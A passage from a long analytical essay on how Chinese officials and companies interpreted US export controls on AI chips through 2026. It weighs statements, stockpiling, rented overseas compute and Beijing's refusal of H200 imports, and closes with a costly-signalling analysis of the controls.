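| April 2024 | Xi | Suppression of trade and technology | A field for cooperation |
| November 2024 | Xi | Denial of the right to development | A field for cooperation |
| 17 November 2026 | Foreign Ministry | Suppression of high-tech industries | Not mentioned in the reported reply |
| 1 December 2026 | MOFCOM | Suppression of AI and other industries | Named as a target |

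At the summits, Chinese leaders raised AI as an area for cooperation between the two countries and raised the chip controls separately, as an economic grievance. They were therefore probably not trying to show that they had understood a warning about AI.

### A loophole or a new restriction?

Washington presented the November rule as closing a loophole, while Beijing treated it as a new restriction. The press often adopted Washington's word, as in NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The difference mattered because the truce rested on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). A new restriction would break that understanding, but closing a loophole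 would not. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, thought the fallout could depend on whether Beijing accepted Washington's description.

Each side had a reasonable case. A Chinese company that rents restricted chips in Malaysia gets much the same benefit as one that buys them, so anyone judging by the purpose of the earlier rules would see BIS as filling a gap. But a company that had relied on BIS's old advice about computing services would call the rule new.

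The Business Times reports that under the rule, Chinese companies can still rent computing capacity from data centres in the United States. This fits neither description well. It would be a large gap in a rule meant to hold Chinese AI below a fixed level. It makes more sense if the aim was to keep Chinese customers where American officials can watch them and cut them off, though BIS did not give that as its reason.

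The two governments had argued over the word "loopholes" before. In June 2026 a reporter asked MOFCOM about a US Commerce Department move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip rules. Both Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) and Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) put "so-called" before the phrase. The spokeswoman, He Yongqian, repeated that Washington abused export controls in the name of national security and asked it to stop discriminating against China, but she did not dispute any detail of the move.

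Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times he worried that Washington could call any ordinary commercial channel a "security loophole", so that each closure would prepare for the next. His fear has some basis, since BIS barred the A800 and H800 a year after setting a test that allowed them. American officials would answer that they closed those channels because Chinese buyers used them to get around the purpose of the rules, which could also be true.

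Beijing accused Washington of breaking an agreement, but a week later it extended the suspension of its own mineral controls. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University's Center for American Studies described this as keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce. He told The Straits Times that China retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further.

### What Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted

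Chinese commentators have explained the controls in three ways: as an attempt to cap Chinese AI, as an attempt to contain China in general, with AI as one part, and as a product of US domestic politics and commercial interest. These explanations are compatible, and some commentators hold more than one.

Comments on the November rule often explain it in terms of AI. Chinese experts interviewed by Global Times connected it to a broader American push to curb China's AI development and insisted that the push would fail. Chen Hong, who directs an institute of country and region studies at East China Normal University, argued that the restrictions would make training more expensive but that algorithms and efficiency mattered as well as chips. "The US can raise costs but not cap China's growth," he said. Chen thus believed that Washington wanted to limit Chinese AI but could not enforce a limit.

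Investors seem to have partly agreed with him. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 percent, respectively. SMIC, which could gain if Chinese developers have to buy domestic chips, rose by as much as 9 percent. Because these investors had money at stake, their reaction is harder to dismiss as propaganda than a quotation in a state newspaper. But they were judging profits, and a fall of under 7 percent does not suggest they thought Washington had capped Chinese AI.

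General containment is the older explanation, and the one closest to Xi's own words. In October 2022 Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote that the United States most feared China's steady development, and above all that China would overtake it in total economic output within ten years. He thought China should respond by continuing to develop. Larry Lang, an economist based in Hong Kong, compared the controls with American pressure on Japan's chip industry in 1985 and accused Washington of trying to annihilate China's chip industry. He predicted that the attempt would fail because the Chinese market was so large. Commenters mocked this prediction, and one asked whether a market could produce technology.

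According to CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, Chinese leaders had reached a similar view well before AI became the issue. The turning point was April 2018, when the United States cut ZTE off from American chips. That July, a science ministry newspaper began a series on 35 foreign-controlled "chokepoint" technologies, seven of them directly related to chips. In November, Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told an audience of national leaders to learn from the "disaster" of ZTE and reduce China's dependence on imported electronics and software.

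CSIS concluded that by the time Biden took office, China's leaders were convinced that they could never rely on the United States for chips and that harsher measures would come. The timing, breadth and sophistication of the October 2022 rules still surprised them. If CSIS is right, the rules mostly confirmed what Beijing already believed about American intentions. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong made a similar point about the November 2026 rule, saying that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States within two or three years and that "the timeline has accelerated but hasn't changed".

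CSIS based its account on speeches, Chinese publications and interviews with executives and officials, many of them American. It acknowledged that China had a policy of self-reliance before the ZTE case in 2018, though the events of that year can be read as the policy's origin. It is harder to establish how much the leadership's view of American aims changed in 2022, because few outsiders know what Xi's advisers told him.

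Explanations based on American domestic politics became more common in November 2026, when there was plenty of evidence for them. Chen called the new rule hasty and attributed it to pressure from Congress and power struggles between departments. He argued that the Commerce Department was eager to prove it had not gone soft on China. He also saw a commercial motive in the exemption for companies with American parents. BIS could reply that such companies are easier to supervise and must file monthly reports, so the exemption alone does not prove that the rule served American business.

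Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), held a milder version of the same view. He told The Straits Times that Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while Washington "tries to decide what they want to do". He added that China had many options and that its response would depend on the effect on Chinese companies.

If Beijing shares Zhou's view that Washington has not made up its mind, it has reason to wait rather than decide whether to respect a firm limit, and perhaps to deal directly with a president who seems friendlier than his agencies. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, believed that Beijing saw Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as a "huge victory" because it showed that Trump still favoured exports. Zhao denied that China had extended its mineral suspension as a reward for it. Wilder was judging Beijing's mood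 from outside, while Zhao was explaining Chinese policy to a foreign news agency, and neither claimed to know what Xi had said in private.

### Did anyone name a permitted level?

The closest thing to a specific level came from the chip industry in October 2022, and it concerned chip factories. Semiconductor Bellwether, a widely read account on the Chinese social media platform WeChat, advised companies to give up for the moment on making 7-nanometre chips with American tools and instead expand production of older types, such as 90 and 55 nanometres, using Chinese equipment. The writer considered these older processes safe because the new rules did not cover them.

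The writer wanted Chinese companies to work within the American threshold, where they would be undisturbed, while they built up Chinese suppliers and prepared to return to advanced chips beyond it. "We cannot return to the old ways," the writer warned, meaning dependence on American machines.

In Lima, Xi described a different kind of limit. He said neither country should deprive the other of its right to development "so as to maintain its leading status". He evidently thought Washington wanted to stay ahead, and American officials had given him reason to think so since Sullivan spoke of "as large of a lead as possible". Hu similarly thought Washington feared being overtaken. Such a limit moves as the US advances. China could respect it only by agreeing to remain second, which no Chinese leader could accept in public.

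On 23 November 2026, a reporter asked Guo about Trump's statement that he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips, and whether the two governments were negotiating over such sales. According to Global Times, Guo replied that China had already made clear its position on American export controls. He did not use the opportunity to accept or reject the idea of a second-best chip.

### How much can public statements show?

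Chinese officials adjust their words to their audience. When Xi spoke of containment in March 2023, China Daily printed the sentence in Chinese but left it out of the English version on the same page, which kept his call for the country to have the courage to fight. The omission probably didn't hide the remark, because foreign reporters translated it immediately. Two days later, McDonald (2023) wrote in *Xi accuses Biden of a ‘containment’ strategy that poses ‘unprecedented, severe challenges’* that Chinese leaders thought the United States wanted to sabotage their country. CSIS found an earlier omission, in November 2018, when state media removed the phrase "self-reliance" from the foreign editions of a speech by Xi. Officials had grown more secretive about industrial policy after their Made in China 2025 plan alarmed other governments.

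The official Chinese and US accounts of the April 2024 telephone call between Xi and Biden differ widely. In the Chinese account, Xi protests at length about technology and Biden promises that the United States does not want to curtail China's development. The White House account includes neither. In it, Biden insists that he will keep American technology from being used against US security "without unduly limiting trade and investment". The Chinese account omits that sentence, so someone who read only that version would have seen Biden's assurance without the exception he attached to it.

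State media also choose which experts to quote. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, and its commentators rarely depart far from the official position. Chen's and Ma's predictions that the controls will fail therefore show what its editors consider suitable to print. Zhou and Zhao, who spoke to a foreign news agency, were more willing to describe Beijing as waiting. But Zhou works for the ministry that would carry out any retaliation, so he had reason to present retaliation as still possible.

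Protests about containment are therefore poor evidence for choosing between the explanations. Beijing would complain of containment whether it believed Washington wanted to cap its AI or saw only a trade dispute and hoped to get the chips back, because the word appeals to other developing countries and to patriotic readers at home. The complaint is better evidence of what Beijing cares about. Xi has repeated it since 2023, both in Chinese and in person to the American president, and he eventually listed development alongside Taiwan.

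The lack of any mention of a permitted level for Chinese AI is also weak evidence that Chinese planners had none in mind. If they had privately worked out how far they could go before Washington responded more harshly, they would still have had good reason to keep quiet, because naming the level publicly would have conceded that the United States had a say in it.

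## What does China's conduct show that it believed?

A Chinese leader can adjust a statement to its audience at little cost. Building a chip factory or turning away a shipment costs real money, so conduct may reveal more about how Beijing read the controls. Three readings would have led to different behaviour:

- If Chinese leaders saw a red line, they should have kept Chinese AI below some level or asked Washington for terms.
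- If they saw a lasting cap, they should have replaced American suppliers and hidden their progress.
- If they thought the controls were temporary, they should have stockpiled American chips and waited.

These predictions partly overlap. A government that expected a lasting cap would also stockpile, to cover the years before its own chips were ready. Companies did much of the buying and renting, and their conduct is better evidence of what they needed for their next model than of what Xi Jinping thought.

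### Did Beijing ask for terms?

In talks with Washington, Beijing demanded an end to the controls and eased its own limits on rare earths in return for particular products. No public account of those talks includes an offer by Beijing to restrain Chinese AI.

Xi did accept one limit on AI at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, days after BIS restricted rented computing power. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions. Like the nuclear pledge in Lima, this agreement concerns how both countries use AI. Bessent stressed that it would not stop either country from pursuing a technological lead, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

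Chinese companies came a little closer to seeking terms. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without action, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. But the companies were asking for more chips. BIS's licence conditions for the H200 cover who uses the chips and how many China gets, so even an approved application would not have committed anyone to building a weaker model.

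### Self-reliance began before 2022

China has spent heavily on replacing American suppliers, as one would expect if its leaders saw a lasting cap. But much of the spending came too early to be a response to the October 2022 rules. The government set up its main chip investment fund, the Big Fund, in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then raised about 204 billion more in 2019 and another 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in May 2024.

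The 2024 round was as large as the other two combined, so the 2022 rules may well have increased China's effort. But the 2019 round was also nearly 50% larger than the 2014 round, and it followed the 2018 ZTE ban. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study of China's chip strategy, considers that ban the turning point.

Other American measures from those years support him. In 2018 Washington began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling SMIC its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only ASML makes these machines, which print the finest chip patterns. Without that pressure, SMIC would have received its first one in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips.

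The release date of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone is a poor guide to what prompted it. Huawei put the phone on sale in August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, and many people took it as China's answer to the October 2022 rules. But a phone chip takes years to develop. SMIC, which made the phone's 7-nanometre processor, had achieved 7-nanometre production in 2022 with older machines, by splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures, as CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains. The phone is therefore better evidence of how Huawei responded to losing TSMC.

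China would probably have pursued self-reliance even without BIS's October 2022 rules, so its self-reliance policy cannot prove how Beijing read them. A change in policy after the rules would be better evidence. The state has since put more effort into AI itself, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a national network to pool computing power, as RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes. But *Full Stack* also describes Beijing's goals for AI as mainly economic, and a government with those goals would want to support the industry whatever it thought of the controls.

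Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main substitute for Nvidia's. The US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* put China's output of AI chips, mostly Ascends, at roughly a million. Of these, 300,000 to 600,000 were the flagship Ascend 910C, which was slightly worse than Nvidia's H20 for training.

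Huawei may fall further behind Nvidia even if it grows rapidly. The Council on Foreign Relations generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. On those figures, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia is also making more and better chips. Beijing has been trying to replace American suppliers, but eight years after the ZTE ban, Chinese AI companies still depended on them.

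### Stockpiles and rented chips

Huawei could not have made so many Ascends without a stockpile. Until 2024, a shell company illegally obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from TSMC, according to AI Frontiers. ChinaTalk reported that in April 2026 much of Huawei's production still relied on TSMC silicon it had stockpiled before the controls tightened. China's internet companies also bought about 790,000 of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips before BIS barred those chips in 2023, by CSIS's count.

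This stockpiling fits a belief that the controls were temporary. But Huawei used the stored silicon to build up its own line of processors rather than wait for Washington to relent, which makes more sense if it expected the shortage to last.

Chinese companies also rented computing power abroad. ChinaTalk estimated that rentals supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put the overall share at about 30 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected rentals to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Rentals would then have made up nearly a third of China's expected total of 8.8 million, with American-designed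 chips providing about 65 percent of that total.

Smuggling also added to China's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, or about a third of its compute, with a possible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia and buy others from smugglers still depend on American technology, and they are clearly not holding their AI below an American limit. A company that needs to train a model this year will look for the best chips it can get, whether it expects the controls to last two years or twenty. Beijing tolerated the rentals, perhaps because they gave Chinese laboratories American computing power without filling Chinese data centres with American chips.

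The November rule showed how much the companies had relied on this. The Straits Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors "It sets everyone back in China", and that Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Even if these companies had been preparing to lose American chips, they were not ready by November 2026.

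### Hidden supercomputers, public models

China has become more secretive about its supercomputers. Its machines led the Top500, a twice-yearly world ranking, from 2013 until 2018. By 2021 specialists believed China was running two exascale machines, but their operators had entered neither in the ranking. The operators had good reason to keep quiet, because BIS had added Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List in 2019 and again in April 2021.

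That fits the prediction that China would hide its progress, but the secrecy also began before October 2022. It was incomplete too, since in 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, for a simulation it had run on one of the unlisted machines.

CSIS suggested that China might go further and disguise large AI clusters as aluminium smelters or other industrial sites that use a lot of power. This was a forecast, and CSIS gave no example of a hidden cluster. Inc. Russia thought it had found signs of one in official statistics, because China's industry ministry reports a national AI computing capacity about six thousand times that of the Chinese machines in the Top500. Most of that gap probably exists because the two figures measure different things. The Top500 tests individual machines on 64-bit calculations, whereas AI capacity figures usually cover whole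 data centres at lower precision, which gives much higher numbers.

China publishes a good deal about its AI capacity. Inspur, which is on the Entity List, projected in a report with the research company IDC that China's intelligent computing power would rise by 87.9 percent in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Most leading Chinese developers also let anyone download their best models, so American researchers can test the models directly. In July 2026 Xi renewed his support for open-source AI, though speakers on the Sinica Podcast expected Beijing to restrict which models go abroad. A government trying to hide how close it was to an American limit would be unlikely to encourage its companies to publish the evidence.

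### The chips Beijing turned away

China's response to the chips Washington allowed it to buy is better evidence of what it believed, because Beijing had a real choice. If it had seen the controls as a red line, buying the permitted chips would have been the natural way to stay on the safe side. If it had thought the controls were temporary, it would have had little reason to refuse chips while it waited. Only a government worried about long-term dependence would have had a strong reason to refuse them.

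Beijing began discouraging purchases of the H20 within weeks of Washington's decision in July 2025 to allow sales again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors", hidden features that could let outsiders track or disable the chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The concern had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. In the following months, Beijing barred government-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

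The H200 was harder for China to refuse than the H20 because it was about six times as powerful and no Chinese chip matched it for training. After Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales, Chinese officials held emergency meetings. They considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January they allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) reported that by March Nvidia had received orders and was restarting production.

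Purchases had stalled by mid-May. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. One source cited in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) said the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of unspecified changes on the American side. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August.

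By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

### Few orders or few permissions?

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s and similar chips to China. She gave no reason. Sales of these products to China were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

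Three days later Bessent blamed the Chinese side, citing a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips. When an interviewer pointed out that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China, he said he expected no change in US policy, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Nvidia said its "limited shipments" had been legal and complained that licensing had taken more than half a year and allowed only limited volumes.

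Bessent's explanation is misleading if he meant that Chinese companies did not want the chips. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had sought licences to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, and that BIS had approved about a quarter of that number. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or $900,000, on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

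Bessent was closer to the truth if he meant orders that Beijing would let companies complete. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused to accept H200 deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). BIS had also approved the sale of far more chips than Nvidia appears to have sold, so although American licensing may have caused delays earlier, it was not the main obstacle by the autumn.

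Nvidia's decision to stop is harder to explain. It may have given up on a market that Beijing was closing. But the timing suggests it may have wanted to reassure Washington. It announced the halt days after Jensen Huang's resignation, on the same day its board created a committee to oversee export compliance. By late November, the US government still allowed sales, Beijing still restricted imports, and Nvidia had stopped supplying the chips.

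### Why refuse them?

One explanation for Beijing's reluctance is security. The US government requires H200s to pass through American territory so that it can collect its 25 percent cut, and Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone could tamper with them there, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. That worry would justify keeping the chips out of government data centres, but it does not explain as well why officials let the largest AI companies use them for training, which is some of the most valuable computing in the country.

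Wounded pride may have affected how China responded to the H20. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that some Chinese leaders had found Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology insulting. But Lutnick had also described a strategy of keeping China dependent, which even a Chinese official who felt no insult could have taken as a reason to refuse the chips.

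The details of China's conduct fit industrial policy best. Officials considered tying purchases of the H200 to purchases of Chinese chips, then proposed allowing the H200 for training, where Chinese chips lagged most, and reserving inference for Chinese suppliers. This would guarantee customers for Huawei and its Chinese competitors while still giving Chinese laboratories some access to better training chips. It would also reduce China's dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.

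Recent orders for Nvidia graphics cards complicate this explanation. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, which are less powerful and comply with US rules. If Beijing lets the cards in, they will compete with the Chinese chips it is trying to protect. Beijing may want to keep companies supplied until Huawei can make enough chips, or it may not have decided what to do.

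Beijing may also have been bargaining. A buyer who seems willing to do without the H200 has a better chance of being offered Blackwell, and Trump did start talking about selling Blackwell to China in a few years. But the refusal left Chinese companies short of compute in the meantime, and most of the details suggest that Beijing did not want its AI industry to depend on American permission. One would expect this conduct if Beijing thought Washington might withdraw that permission at any time, whatever Chinese laboratories did. It is poor evidence that Beijing thought it would be safe at 21,000 TPP, or at any other level in the rules.

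### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models in late 2026 perform about as well on dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. It cites the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, but developers may choose a model for its low price. Six months is probably the safer figure, and even that is a small gap for a country with about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power.

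Chinese developers have used their chips efficiently, but American companies say they have also trained their models on the answers of stronger American ones. This technique, called distillation, takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

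Leading Chinese laboratories do not talk as if they had accepted a limit. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu, told Elon Musk on social media that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That same month, Washington briefly restricted Mythos as too dangerous for foreigners to use. The restriction should have been the clearest American signal to Chinese developers of which capability to avoid, and it covered the same model that Tang named as his target.

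Some Chinese priorities could look like restraint. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies as a whole cared more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about a race to artificial general intelligence. He attributed this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, according to AI Frontiers.

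The delays that followed the November rule also came from a shortage of compute. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but one source told Reuters that the restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Neither company was reported to be holding back a finished model to avoid provoking Washington. A laboratory might do so quietly, and while compute is this scarce, outsiders would have trouble telling a deliberate pause from a delay caused by a lack of chips.

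Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, Chinese laboratories will be able to decide how far to develop their models without depending on which chips Washington lets them buy.

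## Why would a costly action be believed when words are not?

Whether the US government wanted to hold back all Chinese AI or worried only about Chinese weapons, it would probably have denied imposing a blockade and talked about missiles. Chinese leaders could therefore learn little from such denials, even sincere ones. Theorists of costly signalling would expect them to learn more from the chip controls, because withholding chips cost Americans money. How much more they could learn depends on who lost the money and on whether a government worried only about weapons would have accepted the same losses.

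### How a price makes a message believable

The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. Every job applicant can claim to be capable, so employers ignore the claim. If weaker applicants find a degree too hard to earn, employers can use degrees to pick out the stronger ones, even if nobody learned anything useful at university. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) recounts how political scientists later applied this idea to governments, which often have good reason to bluff.

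In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on a shared convention, such as a diplomatic note, and a lying government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is something the observer believes the other side could not easily fake. Sullivan's phrase "small yard, high fence" was a signal, while the refusal to let Nvidia sell the H100 to China was closer to an index, because the sales were actually lost. The observer still has to decide what an index is evidence of. Jervis later argued that governments tend to see a rival's conduct as more planned and coordinated than it is, so a Chinese official might see a strategy in a rule that American departments fought over as they wrote it.

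Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for leaders to send a costly signal. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset that they cannot recover, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, since they lose nothing if the threat works, but they also run a greater risk of war because they cannot easily back down if the rival resists.

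According to Reiter (2025), in *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Schelling proposed tying hands in the 1950s, when the United States needed to convince others that it would fight for distant interests. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, later pointed out that mobilising troops costs a government money immediately but also makes it more likely to win a war. In his model, which included both effects, leaders could still bluff, so a rival cannot rule out a bluff just because an action is expensive.

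Quek distinguishes four mechanisms by when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A reducible cost is one that a government pays in advance and partly recovers if it carries out its threat. An example is the cost of bomb shelters, which are worth their price only if war comes.

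| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Closest match in the chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge over the H20 |
| Installment costs | Over time | No | Sales lost in each quarter that a ban lasts |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, carrying out the threat recovers some of them | Spending on mines outside China, if it made further controls cheaper to sustain |
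| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a retreat triggers them | Political punishment for relaxing the controls |

The two added mechanisms help explain a puzzle that Jervis noticed. President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 cost little and barely improved the American military position, yet governments send such signals all the time. Quek answers that low-cost steps can still make a war less costly to fight. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received the report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. He had other alarming intelligence that day, so the hospital report may not have prompted his proposal, but a bluffing government might not have bothered to give such an order.

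*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the same four mechanisms to AI. A government can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models. It can sink costs in testing facilities or in a licensing system for algorithms. The brief counts verifying AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres as installment costs because they take continuing effort. Its examples of reducible costs include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

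These examples mostly concern a government or company that restrains its own AI, whereas the chip controls restrict someone else's. CSET also defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers for backing down or failing to keep its word, which describes tied hands well but leaves out sunk costs. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* is more useful here when it cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. For example, Beijing might draw a conclusion about its own AI from a rule that US officials wrote to satisfy Congress.

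Words can sometimes be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a state that can respond to a threat by arming, finding new allies or striking first. A government that makes a hostile statement risks provoking these responses, so the listener has some reason to believe the statement. In the model, a determined government may also keep quiet to avoid provoking them, even when speaking would have prevented a war. The short notice BIS gave in 2022 is consistent with this motive for silence, since it left Chinese companies little time to stockpile.

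### Two kinds of government

The mathematics of belief shows how much a costly action can teach. Suppose Beijing begins by thinking it equally likely that Washington wants a general cap on Chinese AI and that it has narrow military aims. Suppose also that a capping government would impose chip controls with a probability of 0.9 and a narrowly military-minded one with a probability of 0.6. Once the controls appear, Bayes' rule gives the probability that Washington wants a cap:

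(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

Beijing's estimate has risen only ten points because a government with narrow aims would often have imposed the controls too. If the probability of such a government imposing them were 0.2, the estimate would be 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82 percent. If the probability were 0.9, the estimate would stay at 50 percent, however much the controls cost.

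Cost matters in this calculation only if it discourages one kind of government more than the other. A government worried about a few weapons programmes might be unwilling to lose billions of dollars in sales, while one that wanted to hold back all Chinese AI might accept that loss. The cost would then lower the second figure from 0.6 towards 0.2. If both governments would willingly accept the loss, or if neither would notice it, the cost adds nothing to the calculation.

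For the October 2022 rules, a figure near 0.6 is easier to defend than one near 0.2, although their breadth seems at first to favour the lower figure. Restrictions on named military buyers had already failed, so a government that cared only about the Chinese military had a good reason to restrict everyone.

Repetition can build confidence, though less than it seems to. If Beijing treated the rules of 2022, 2023, 2024 and November 2026 as four separate pieces of evidence, each as informative as in the 60 percent case, its belief in a general cap would rise from 60 to 69, 77 and then 84 percent. But the later rules were largely repairs to the earlier ones. Once BIS had restricted the A100, a government with either aim would have wanted to stop sales of the A800, so the repair is weak evidence of which aim it had.

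### Who paid for the controls?

Nvidia's shareholders bore much of the direct cost. If the company could deduct its full $4.5 billion charge over the H20 at the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the government lost about $945 million in revenue, roughly a fifth of what its decision cost the company. The president also risked angering an influential company, a political risk that these figures don't include. But a decision reveals less about a government's priorities when others bear most of the financial cost.

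The controls also hurt companies in allied countries. The Dutch firm ASML lost the chance to sell its best machines to SMIC, and data-centre operators in South-East Asia now stand to lose Chinese tenants. The controls harmed Washington too, by straining its relations with friendly governments and giving foreign firms an incentive to stop using American parts. Chinese analysts could reasonably take Washington's willingness to quarrel with allies as a sign that it was serious, but they could also conclude that the allies had few alternatives and that Washington risked little by quarrelling with them.

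The Treasury has had a larger stake in chip exports since Trump gave it a 25 percent share of H200 sales to China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and similar chips in a single quarter, which would have brought in about $600 million if the fee applied to all of them. Refusing to allow Blackwell sales now costs the government revenue of its own, so the refusal is better evidence of American priorities than a ban was in 2022. But the fee makes approvals weaker evidence, because a government that earns money from each licence may approve a chip it considers dangerous. Beijing can no longer assume that Washington thinks a licensed chip is harmless.

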